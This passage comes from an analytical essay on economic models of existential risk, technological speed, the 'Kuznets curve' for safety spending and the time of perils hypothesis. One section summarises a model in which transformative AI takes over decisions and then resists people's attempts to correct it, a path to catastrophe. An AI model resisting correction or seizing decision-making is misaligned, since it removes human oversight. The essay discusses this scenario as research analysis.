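| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.071 |
| 2 | 4 times | 0.100 |

At $\zeta = 0$ the hazard doesn't depend on speed, which makes it a state risk. At $\zeta = 0.5$, acceleration raises the annual hazard but still lowers the total risk. The urn is further along the same scale, and beyond it are dangers for which acceleration raises the total risk too.

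Shared protection is one reason $\zeta$ might be below 1. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens cuts the risk from every biological experiment under way by the same proportion, however many there are. Suppose laboratories will run ten risky experiments. If they run one a year, the government has to pay for ten years of monitoring. If they run all ten in one year, the government can spend the same money on ten times as much monitoring that year, which makes the experiments safer. This works only for protection that experiments can share. Ten laboratories working at once need ten sets of safety equipment, so running the experiments in the same year saves nothing.

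The main reason to expect $\zeta$ above 1 is that people learn from one experiment before they begin the next. Suppose each of ten experiments would add 0.01 to $H$ if researchers learned nothing from the others, but they could use the first result to halve the danger of the rest. The ten experiments would add 0.01 + 9 × 0.005 = 0.055 if run in sequence, and 0.10 if run all at once. The benefit of running them in sequence depends on having enough time to study the first result, and on the first experiment giving a warning that the experimenters survive. People learn little by waiting between inventions if the dangerous one seems safe until it kills everyone.

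New technologies can also be dangerous in combination. An accident that a government could normally manage may be too much for it during another emergency. If the danger came entirely from pairs of inventions that arrive together, doubling the number arriving each year would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, which gives a $\zeta$ of about 2.

Racing can change the number of draws as well as their timing. If progress speeds up because five companies are secretly repeating the same dangerous experiment, society takes the risk five times for one advance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety as they compete to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of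 a cutoff and lowers it on the other. The same gain in speed can therefore come with more danger or less, depending on the competition and on what companies do with the extra resources, so a single value of $\zeta$ can't describe all accelerations.

If technology has grown at a roughly constant rate for a long time, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner suppose for the sake of argument, the historical record can't show whether pace matters, because pace has hardly varied. They infer from the same supposition that if existential risk has risen, later inventions must be more dangerous than earlier ones. Someone who blames the rise on faster progress would first have to show that progress had sped up.

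Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of acceleration on transition risk ambiguous. That seems right to me only in that no general rule exists; particular technologies may well have a clear answer. The case for a $\zeta$ above 1 is fairly strong for a frontier virology laboratory, where researchers can study each result before going further, and weaker for inventions whose dangers would be no clearer after another ten years.

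### Postponing a draw and cancelling it

The society that draws a hundred balls at a risk of 0.1% each finishes in 50 years if it draws two a year. If it draws one a year, it has drawn only half of them by then, and its risk so far is 4.9% instead of 9.5%. After another fifty years it has drawn the rest and its total risk is also 9.5%, so slowing down has postponed the danger. If it stops for good after the fiftieth ball, however, it never faces the risk from the other fifty, and its total risk from the urn stays at 4.9%.

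Confusing these two policies leads to an apparent paradox. When $\zeta$ is between 0 and 1, a slower path to the same technology is more dangerous, and the danger grows without limit as the speed approaches zero. Yet at a speed of exactly zero there is no transition risk. Suppose $\zeta = 0.5$ and a stretch of progress adds 0.05 to $H$ at 2% growth a year, which takes 50 years. At 0.02% growth, the same stretch takes 5,000 years and adds 0.5, but only 0.005 of that comes in the first 50 years. Over those 50 years, the very slow society looks almost as safe as one that has stopped, because it has barely progressed. Its high total risk would build up over thousands of years, and only if it kept going.

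This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner can say both that complete stagnation is the safest path when transition risk is the only danger, and that faster growth can be safer than slower growth.

In practice, a ban on an invention may fall somewhere between postponing it and cancelling it. Suppose an invention has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and governments ban it under a treaty that has a 1% hazard of collapsing each year. After 50 years there is a 39% chance that the treaty has failed and somebody has built the invention, so the risk so far is about 3.9%. After 200 years it is 8.6%, and in the long run it reaches the full 10%. A ban reduces the eventual risk only if it has some chance of lasting forever, which requires its hazard of collapse to fall towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise it only delays the risk. The delay may still be very valuable if people use it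 to make the invention less dangerous, but then the reduction comes from what they learn and not from the ban itself.

Jones's stopping rule assumes that once society decides it is rich enough, it stops inventing for good and the danger is over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set out to correct this kind of model in December 2025, because real societies that stop inventing still live with whatever they have already invented.

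### The safest speed when both dangers are present

Adding the two kinds of risk gives a simple formula for the best speed. Let $h$ be the state hazard per year. One unit of technological progress takes $1/g$ years, so it adds

$$R(g) = \frac{h}{g} + c\,g^{\zeta-1}$$

to $H$. The first term falls as growth speeds up. If $\zeta$ is 1 or less, the second term doesn't rise either, so faster is always safer and there is no best finite speed. If $\zeta$ is above 1, the second term rises with speed, and the total is lowest where the two effects balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

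$$g^{*} = \left(\frac{h}{c\,(\zeta-1)}\right)^{1/\zeta}.$$

Let $\zeta = 2$ and $c = 2.5$, values chosen for illustration and not as estimates. One unit of progress then has a transition hazard of 0.05 when growth is 2% a year. One unit is the stretch of technology in the first section's example, which took fifty years at the faster pace.

| Growth per year | Years taken | Transition part of H | Total risk if state hazard is 0.1% a year | Total risk if state hazard is 0.01% a year |
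|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 0.0125 | 19.1% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.025 | 11.8% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 50 | 0.05 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 4% | 25 | 0.10 | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.25 | 22.9% | 22.2% |

With the higher state hazard, the safest growth rate is 2%. With the lower one, it is about 0.6%, and growth at that rate takes 158 years and has a total risk of 3.1%. Missing the safest rate by a moderate amount adds little risk. Growing at half or twice that rate raises $H$ by a quarter, but growing at five times that rate raises it to 2.6 times the minimum.

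At the safest speed, the state hazard per year is $\zeta - 1$ times the transition hazard per year, so the two are equal when $\zeta = 2$. A society that believed $\zeta = 2$ could compare the yearly danger from what it already has with the yearly danger from what it is inventing, and slow down if the inventions were more dangerous. The answer would change as technology advanced. For example, if the next set of inventions were four times as dangerous as the last, with $c$ rising from 2.5 to 10, the safest speed would halve. A society should therefore move faster when the danger comes from existing conditions and slower when it comes from new experiments, and it may have to do both at once in different fields.

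The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper gives the hazard functions for each kind of risk but doesn't add them together in this way. The December 2025 version does discuss the combination, according to a passage that 2PM quotes. When the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation ($\zeta > 1$), state risk is a reason to grow faster and transition risk is a reason to grow more slowly. The growth rate that minimises total risk may then be finite, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive." Gan cites a later version, dated 5 January 2026.

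The formula shows why the safest growth rate might be high, as the paper's abstract claims. Suppose the state hazard and the transition hazard are both 0.1% a year when growth is 2%. The safest growth rate is then 2% if $\zeta$ is 2, but 3.2% if $\zeta$ is 1.5, 7.6% if it is 1.2 and 16% if it is 1.1. Unless faster growth makes inventions considerably more dangerous, it adds little transition risk, and even a modest state hazard outweighs the increase.

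But the conclusion that the safest growth rate is positive is very weak. In the illustration with $\zeta = 2$, a state hazard of one in a million a year makes the safest growth rate about 0.06%, at which technology takes 1,100 years to double. Hardly anyone who wants slower progress would object to growth that slow. 2PM is wrong to claim that slower progress is safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". Slowing down is safer whenever growth starts above $g^*$ and doesn't end up too far below it. With a state hazard of 0.01% a year, an economy whose technology grows at an ordinary 2% would start above $g^*$, so slowing down within that limit would make it safer.

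The formula also assumes that society will make the progress. Whether it should depends on how dangerous the world is beyond the stretch. In the illustration with a state hazard of 0.1% a year, crossing the stretch at the safest speed adds 0.10 to $H$, as much as standing still adds in a century. If the world beyond is perfectly safe, the society that crosses has the lower total after year 100. If that world is half as dangerous as the present one, its total is lower only after year 150. If that world is no safer, its total is never lower.

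If every later stretch has the same $h$ and the same $c$, catastrophe is again certain eventually, and speed affects only how long civilisation lasts. At 2% growth the hazard is 0.2% a year, so civilisation survives for 500 years on average. The average is 800 years at 1% growth and 1,000 years at a standstill. The argument that the risk-minimising growth rate is positive therefore depends on later levels of technology being safer than the present one, and the urn model gives no reason to expect that.

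## Do richer societies become safer?

Economic growth could eventually lower existential risk, even though it also brings dangerous inventions, if societies spend more on safety as they get richer. A poor family may keep driving a car with worn brakes because it has more urgent uses for the money, while a rich family would gain little by putting off the repair. If societies behave the same way, the hazard rate would rise while people were still poor enough to accept new dangers in exchange for higher living standards, then fall once they were rich enough to pay for protection. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality rises and then falls as a country develops.

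### The precedent of pollution

The idea comes from environmental economics. In *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), Nancy Stokey modelled a society that chooses how cleanly to produce its goods. While it is poor, it uses the dirtiest and most productive methods, so pollution grows with the economy. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they eventually prefer cleaner air to more goods. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough, pollution falls while the economy keeps growing. Economists call this rise and fall in pollution the environmental Kuznets curve.

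The evidence that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer is mixed. Local air pollutants such as sulphur dioxide fit this pattern fairly well, since they rose in industrialising countries and fell after those countries passed and enforced clean-air laws. But economists' estimates of the income at which pollution peaks vary a good deal with the choice of countries, years and statistical methods. Carbon dioxide fits badly, because the world total was still rising in the mid-2020s even though many rich countries now emit less than they used to. A city that cleans its own air gets most of the benefit, but a country that cuts its carbon emissions shares the benefit with everybody, and existential risk is more like carbon in this respect.

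In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level. He notes that even the curve's supporters don't expect it to prevent irresponsible environmental damage, though it may be enough to prevent the 10–20°C of warming that could threaten human survival.

Unlike a polluted river, a civilisation can't recover if it is destroyed when existential risk is near its peak. The hazard rate therefore has to fall fast enough, not just eventually, to keep cumulative risk finite and preferably small.

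### Aschenbrenner's first model

Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in his 2019 draft, which he revised in 2020. In his model, people are either workers or scientists, and each of them serves either consumption or safety. Safety here covers anything that lowers the chance of catastrophe, from locks on nuclear weapons to laboratory containment. Write $C$ for total consumption and $S$ for the total output of safety. The hazard rate is

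$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, C^{a} S^{-b},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a constant, $a$ measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard and $b$ how strongly safety lowers it. The totals matter rather than the amounts per person, because the danger that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous research the world does altogether.

If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of $2^{a-b}$, and Aschenbrenner calls $a-b$ the scale effect. In his illustration, $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.3, so doubling the whole economy raises the hazard by 7%. With these values, if a growing society always devoted the same share of its people to safety, its hazard would rise forever. If $b$ were larger than $a$, growth would make the same society safer.

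When $a$ is moderately larger than $b$, society can still survive by shifting people into safety work. Aschenbrenner assumes a planner who discounts the future and allocates people in the way that is best for a typical person. As in Jones's models, people value safety more relative to consumption as they get richer, so the planner moves workers, and later scientists, into safety work. In the long run nearly everybody works on safety. Consumption still grows, but more slowly than it could, and the hazard rate falls towards zero.

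In the worst case, even this isn't enough. Suppose population grows by 1% a year and society wants only to keep consumption per person constant. Total consumption then grows by 1% a year, which raises the hazard by $a$%. If nearly everyone works on safety, the output of safety grows by $1+R$% a year, where $R$ measures how much a growing number of researchers raises output per person. The hazard can fall only if

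$$a < b\,(1+R).$$

Aschenbrenner takes a range of 0.5 to 2 for $R$ from earlier research on economic growth. Catastrophe is therefore unavoidable if $a$ is more than 1.5 times $b$ when $R$ is 0.5, or more than three times $b$ when $R$ is 2. With $R$ at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.4, lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 makes catastrophe unavoidable. Halting population growth would not prevent it, because safety technology would also stop improving and the hazard would stay at the same level.

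There is very little evidence on $a$ and $b$. Aschenbrenner argues that $a$ is probably larger, because output and technological risk both seem to have risen over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has probably risen too. He finds no good data on that share. He calls the unavoidable case "surprisingly possible", but sets it aside because nothing anyone does in that case can change the chance of lasting survival.

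### A simpler choice between consumption and safety

In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the four kinds of work with a single decision. Technology $A$ now determines how much society could consume, and it grows at a constant rate whatever the planner does. The planner chooses the share $x$ of possible consumption that people actually keep. Actual consumption is $C = Ax$, and society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous but profitable technologies. The hazard rate is

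$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

If policy never changes, a 1% rise in technology raises the hazard by $\alpha$%. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard by about $\beta$%. Because better technology is always more dangerous in itself, the model is a fair test of whether wealth can offset the danger.

For wealth to offset it, $\beta$ has to be larger than $\alpha$. Replacing $x$ with $C/A$ gives

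$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, A^{\alpha-\beta}\, C^{\beta}.$$

If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, all the gains go to safety. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the technology doubles the hazard and the extra safety divides it by four, so the hazard halves overall. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the two effects cancel, so the hazard depends only on consumption and can fall to zero only if consumption does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard zero consumption as another way of destroying civilisation. They also assume that $\beta$ is above 1, which makes each further sacrifice of consumption less effective than the last.

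### When the sacrifices begin

Giving up 1% of consumption costs society one hundredth of a year's consumption every year and lowers the hazard by $\beta$%. Let $V$ be the value of civilisation's whole future, discounted to the present and measured in years of current consumption. The sacrifice is worth making once

$$\beta\,\lambda\,V > 1.$$

Early on, the hazard is low and poor people value extra consumption highly, so the planner makes no sacrifices at all and the hazard rises with technology. Both $\lambda$ and $V$ grow until the product reaches 1. After that the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep it at 1, which means that

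$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta V}.$$

From then on, the hazard falls exactly as fast as $V$ rises. This is why survival depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value in Jones's models.

If $\gamma$ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes nearly worthless but their lives keep their value, so $V$ grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, $V$ grows by a constant amount each year. The hazard then falls in inverse proportion to time, which is slightly too slow to keep cumulative risk finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If $\gamma$ is below 1, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that $V$ levels off, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

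Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove the result for any discount rate above zero, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations. Patience does affect the size of the hazard. With the parameters of their main simulation, a 10% rise in technology eventually lowers the hazard at each later date by about 2%, while cutting the discount rate by a similar proportion lowers it by about 7%. Persuading governments to give more weight to the future would therefore lower the hazard considerably more than making them a little richer.

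Economists' estimates of $\gamma$ are usually above 1. Aschenbrenner's draft cites studies of how investors price risky assets and how employees respond to wages. These studies are reasonable grounds for choosing 1.5, but they cover people making ordinary choices at ordinary incomes. The argument works only if extra consumption keeps losing value at the same pace when people are ten or a hundred times as rich.

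Technology also has to keep growing fast enough. If it stopped growing exponentially and instead grew as a power of time, then under the same parameters, that power would have to be greater than five. With anything slower, the hazard would still fall towards zero, but cumulative risk would be infinite.

### What the simulation shows

For the simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set $\alpha$ to 1, $\beta$ to 2, $\gamma$ to 1.5, and both growth and the discount rate to 2% a year. The simulated history begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is year 75. They choose the remaining constants so that in year 75 a year of life is worth four years of consumption and the hazard is about 0.1% a year. Their equations give approximately the following path.

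| Years from now | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Share kept | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 100% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 39% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 12% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 403 | 3% | 14 | 0.05% |

At present, $V$ is about 200 years of consumption, so $\beta\lambda V$ is about 0.4 and the planner makes no sacrifice. The product reaches 1 in about 25 years, and the hazard then starts to fall. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

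Suddenly jumping ahead by ten years of technological progress raises that probability by about 0.7 percentage points. A longer acceleration has a second benefit in this model. If the planner knows that growth is about to speed up, the future becomes more valuable. This justifies stricter safety policy even before anyone is richer, as long as society is already making sacrifices.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters partly so that the hazard would start to fall around year 100 and the curve would be easy to see on a chart. They therefore built the turning point 25 years from now into the simulation, and none of these numbers is a forecast.

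The hazard also falls very slowly, by 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve. $H$ is roughly 0.15 over the next century and 0.43 over all time, so about two thirds of the danger lies more than a hundred years away. Although this civilisation gets richer and safer for centuries, it still has a one-in-three chance of destroying itself. The pace of the decline depends heavily on $\gamma$. The hazard would take about 100 years to halve if $\gamma$ were 2, and more than 700 if it were 1.1.

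The hazard falls faster under some other assumptions about safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider independent safeguards that back each other up, so that each extra one multiplies the risk by a fixed fraction. The hazard then eventually falls by 1% a year, halving about every 70 years. In another variant, the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, so the planner begins making them while the hazard is still rising. That fits the past century better than the main version, in which society spends nothing on safety until the peak. The hazard still rises and then falls in these variants, but the total risk along the way changes.

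### Does wealth also help if inventions are the danger?

The simulation covers state risk. For transition risk, the earlier rule that acceleration lowers the total only when $\zeta$ is below 1 assumed that protection doesn't respond to speed. A planner who is already making sacrifices will respond to a more dangerous year by giving up more consumption, and acceleration then lowers the total whenever

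$$\zeta < 1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma-1}.$$

With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1.5, the limit is 5. The next table uses these values to show what happens if society moves twice as fast through a short stretch of progress that adds 0.05 to $H$ at the old speed.

| $\zeta$ | $H$ if protection stays the same | $H$ if the planner responds | Further cut in consumption during the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
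| 1 | 0.050 | 0.029 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.033 | 43% |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 56% |

At $\zeta = 2$, the planner's response turns a doubling of risk into a reduction of a third. But people have to give up 43% of their consumption while the acceleration lasts, which is a lot to expect of any government. The limit also rises above 1 only when these sacrifices begin, which in the simulation is another 25 years away.

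A higher $\gamma$ lowers the limit, even though a higher $\gamma$ is what makes survival possible. People with a high $\gamma$ suffer badly from sudden cuts in consumption, so the planner cuts consumption less when the danger rises.

The formula also treats all protection as shared, like wastewater monitoring, so that one year of sacrifice covers every experiment under way. If each experiment needs its own protection, the advantage of speed disappears. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the formula overstates this advantage, and they conclude only that good policy can widen the range of cases in which faster progress is safer.

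### Does the new model escape the criticism of the old one?

Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's first model is among the best arguments that existential risk will fall, but he has two technical doubts about it. One is that consumption drives the danger in the model, whereas most people who think existential risk is high worry about rogue AI and engineered pathogens. Those dangers grow with technology, so results about consumption may not apply to them.

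He also doubts whether society can reliably become safer by moving more people into safety work. With today's technology, no amount of extra labour could deflect a large asteroid. Scientists could develop the means to deflect one, but that research may increase the danger, because others could use the same technology to steer asteroids towards the Earth. Some of the people most worried about existential risk oppose the research for this reason.

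Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. They are right about the first doubt, since technology now raises the hazard directly. The second doubt seems to me to still apply in a different form. The new model has no separate safety research that could backfire, and society can lower the hazard by banning a technology as well as by hiring people. But requiring $\beta$ to exceed $\alpha$ amounts to assuming that sacrifices can always outpace new dangers. If a discovery lets one person make a deadly virus at home, a society that gives up half its consumption may still not be able to halve the risk.

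The exponents may also change over time. If today's safety tools are weak but later ones are powerful, someone who measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now would wrongly conclude that civilisation was doomed. The opposite mistake is just as possible. The hazard depends on which technologies arrive, in what order, and which institutions are there to handle them, and two constants can't capture that. The models give good reason to expect richer societies to want to spend a larger share of their income on safety, but much weaker reason to believe that this spending will be enough.

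### What if governments spend too little?

Everything so far assumes a single planner acting for the whole world. In practice, protection against existential risk is a global public good. Each country pays the full cost of its own efforts but gets only part of the benefit, so it would rather leave the job to others. Thorstad makes this objection too, and adds that short election cycles and ordinary biases in judgement lead governments to neglect the future even more than a discount rate would suggest.

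A rough calculation suggests that free-riding could cut the chance of lasting survival from 65% to about 25%. It splits the simulated world into five equal blocs, each of which counts only the benefit to its own people. When one bloc gives up 1% of its consumption, the world's hazard falls by only a fifth as much as if every bloc did, so $\beta\lambda V$ has to reach 5 before any bloc acts. The sacrifices then begin about 55 years later than they should, when the hazard is around 0.5% a year.

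Survival remains possible because free-riding of this kind only shrinks the incentive by a constant factor, while growing wealth keeps raising it. Rivalry between states may be worse. Nobody wants a nuclear war, and a single planner for the world would never have built nuclear arsenals. Governments build them because they fear other governments, and getting richer makes the weapons easier to afford without removing that fear.

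There is also evidence that governments already spend far too little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner report an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024) that \$400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower that decade's risk of existential catastrophe from 1.85% by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would use about 0.06% of the world's consumption to cut the risk by about 5%. The estimate implies a $\beta$ of at least 87, whereas the simulation uses 2. With a $\beta$ of 87, today's hazard and the same $V$, the product $\beta\lambda V$ would be about 17, and a sensible planner would have started spending long ago.

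The estimate rests on educated guesses about the risk, and it concerns the first and cheapest measures, so we can infer little from it about what society could achieve by giving up half of its consumption. But it doesn't have to be very accurate to support the objection. Ord estimated that the world spent about \$100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters. Even so, Shulman and Thornley propose spending 400 times Ord's figure each year.

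Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy could weaken or even reverse their result. But they argue that slower progress is safer only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the extra safety that wealth eventually brings. How severe it must be depends on the kind of failure. Faster growth still shortens the dangerous period if governments always spend too little by the same proportion, but the pace of growth matters much more if they respond too late.

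Suppose society follows the planner's rule for how much consumption to give up at each level of technology, but always 20 years late, because governments take that long to notice a danger, agree on what to do and build the institutions. The table uses a simplified version of the simulation. With 2% growth and no delay, this version gives a 62% chance of survival, compared with 65% in the original.

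| Growth of technology per year | Survival if protection responds at once | Survival if protection responds 20 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62% | 47% |
| 5% | 82% | 57% |
| 10% | 91% | 46% |
| 25% | 96% | 0.2% |

If society responds to the hazard immediately, faster growth is always safer. If it responds 20 years late, raising growth from 2% to 5% still helps, but 10% growth is no safer than 2%, and 25% is almost certainly fatal. At 25%, society reaches the turning point in two years, and the hazard is about 27% a year by the time it responds. Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, the argument from wealth seems strongest at ordinary growth rates, where institutions have decades to adjust.

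### When growth itself raises the hazard

Advanced AI could bring much faster growth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study "transformative AI", meaning AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do. They expect output to eventually grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which has historically grown 20–30% a year. In their framework, growth this fast requires AI to take over the important decisions too, because waiting for people to make them would slow growth down.

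They describe two routes from there to catastrophe. An AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing may cause extinction directly. Or its goals may be good at first, but people may be unable to correct it when circumstances change. Rapid growth could then have side effects that start out negligible and become lethal, such as severe climate change or a pollutant whose dangers emerge only later, and the AI would resist when people wanted to change course.

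Let $p_1$ be the probability that transformative AI arrives, $p_2$ that it then takes over, $p_3$ that its goals are bad from the start and $p_4$ that it can't be corrected later. The probability of doom is

$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

If each of the four probabilities is 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that nobody has obtained expert estimates of the separate steps and that their figures are only illustrations.

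Growiec and Prettner's second route is almost the Kuznets curve in reverse. Growth raises the danger after people have lost the power to respond, so their willingness to pay for safety no longer matters. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, by contrast, people respond to the danger by giving up consumption as growth makes them richer.

The two models agree more closely about the choices people can still make before AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner find that if wellbeing has an upper limit, as it does when $\gamma$ is above 1, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all if the risk can't be eliminated. If wellbeing can grow without limit, the planner may accept the risk, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too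 little in making AI safe.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about growth depends on their assumption that AI can't bring explosive growth unless people permanently give up control. If people could keep the power to stop or correct AI systems, growth might be slower than Growiec and Prettner expect, but society could still spend its new wealth on safety.

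## Will the dangerous period end?

Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall. Philosophers call this view the time of perils hypothesis. Risk might fall because humanity becomes richer or wiser, spreads to other planets, or builds an AI that protects it. The hypothesis is relevant to the pace of progress because faster progress can bring safety sooner only if a safer period lies ahead.

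The name "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines the same history unfolding on many planets. Intelligent life discovers science and soon has the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations then place limits on what people may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be many times worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. He later wrote that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six and argues that such a dangerous period can't last long, since humanity will either get the risks under control or destroy itself. This argument applies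 to any very high risk, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

The hypothesis is that risk is high now, will fall within a few centuries, and will then stay very low for a very long time. The last part is easy to overlook. If risk fell from 20% a century to 1% and stayed there, the world would be far safer, but civilisation's expected remaining lifespan would be only ten thousand years.

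### What a safer century is worth

The hypothesis matters most to people who think that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows why, using a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, $v$, and each carries the same risk of extinction, $r$. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

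$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction $f$ and leave later centuries as they were. This raises the chance of surviving the century by $fr$. Survival is worth this century plus everything after it, which comes to $v + v(1-r)/r = v/r$. The benefit is therefore

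$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv.$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it is worth only one century. The starting level cancels out because, in a more dangerous world, the effort is more likely to prevent a catastrophe this century, but the future it saves is shorter.

A reduction of one percentage point is worth less when the risk starts higher. It adds half a century of value if the risk starts at 2%, and a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%. Longer-lasting protection also helps less than one might expect. Eliminating all risk for ten centuries adds ten centuries of value. If the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century adds five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths adds 45 centuries.

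Future centuries may be worth more than the present one, because more people may be alive and their lives may be better. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the paper, calculates that at a 20% risk per century, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5 centuries if value grows linearly, 4.5 if it grows with the square of time and 60.5 if it grows with the cube. Value might grow with the cube of time if settlers spread through space in every direction. If value grew by more than 25% every century forever, the future would be infinitely valuable even at 20% risk. Thorstad rejects endless exponential growth as implausible. If income per person kept growing by 2.1% a year, for example, it would pass $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries.

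Growth in value doesn't have to continue forever to matter, though. If every later century were worth a thousand times as much as this one, the 10% cut would be worth about 80 present centuries. In this model, constant high risk severely limits the value of safety, but the limit depends on how good the future could be.

### How far and how soon the risk must fall

To represent a time of perils, Thorstad supposes that the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, $r_l$. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is now worth

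$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f\,r(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

The first term is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than $fv$. The second is the benefit of reaching the safe future, which can be enormous but shrinks quickly as the dangerous period gets longer.

The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk when $r$ is 20%, as a multiple of the present century's value. The first three rows follow Thorstad's table, and the last applies his formula to a much safer future.

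| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Period lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001% | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 290 | 0.5 |

If existential risk falls from 20% to 1% a century, the result barely changes. A fall to 0.01% changes it a great deal, but only if it happens within about ten centuries. Ord puts natural existential risk at about 0.01% a century, so reaching that level would mean eliminating practically all human-made danger. Reducing the risk much further would require protection from natural risks too.

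Even this wouldn't let civilisation survive indefinitely. At a constant 0.01% a century, it would last a million years on average.

The effect of faster progress also depends on why the risk falls. Suppose the dangerous period lasts four centuries at the present pace, with a 20% risk in each, giving a 41% chance of survival. If the danger comes from existing technologies and a new technology will end it, doubling the pace shortens the period to two centuries and raises the chance of survival to 64%. If the danger comes from the inventions themselves, doubling the pace means facing the same total risk in two centuries, so the chance of survival stays at 41%. But if the period ends only when people have become wiser, and that takes four centuries at any pace, society will face twice as many dangerous inventions before then, and the chance of survival falls to 17%.

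### Will people become wise enough?

The case for high risk today also seems to be a case for high risk later. If existing technologies are powerful enough to destroy civilisation, future ones will probably be even more powerful. Someone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why people will control later technologies better than present ones.

Sagan attributed the danger to human power outgrowing human wisdom, and thought people would be relatively safe once their wisdom caught up. Ord makes the same diagnosis in an essay called *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*. But *High risk, low reward* argues that neither says much about what becoming wiser would involve or how it would reduce the danger so dramatically. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Such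 changes might well help, but the risk would have to fall two-thousandfold to go from 20% to 0.01%.

Ord makes a more ambitious version of the argument, in which humanity as a whole might acquire virtues, such as patience and unity, that most individuals lack. Thorstad doubts that either virtue would be enough. A world government would represent twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so reducing existential risk would be at most twenty times as important to it. For China or India, each with more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments more patient, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than themselves.

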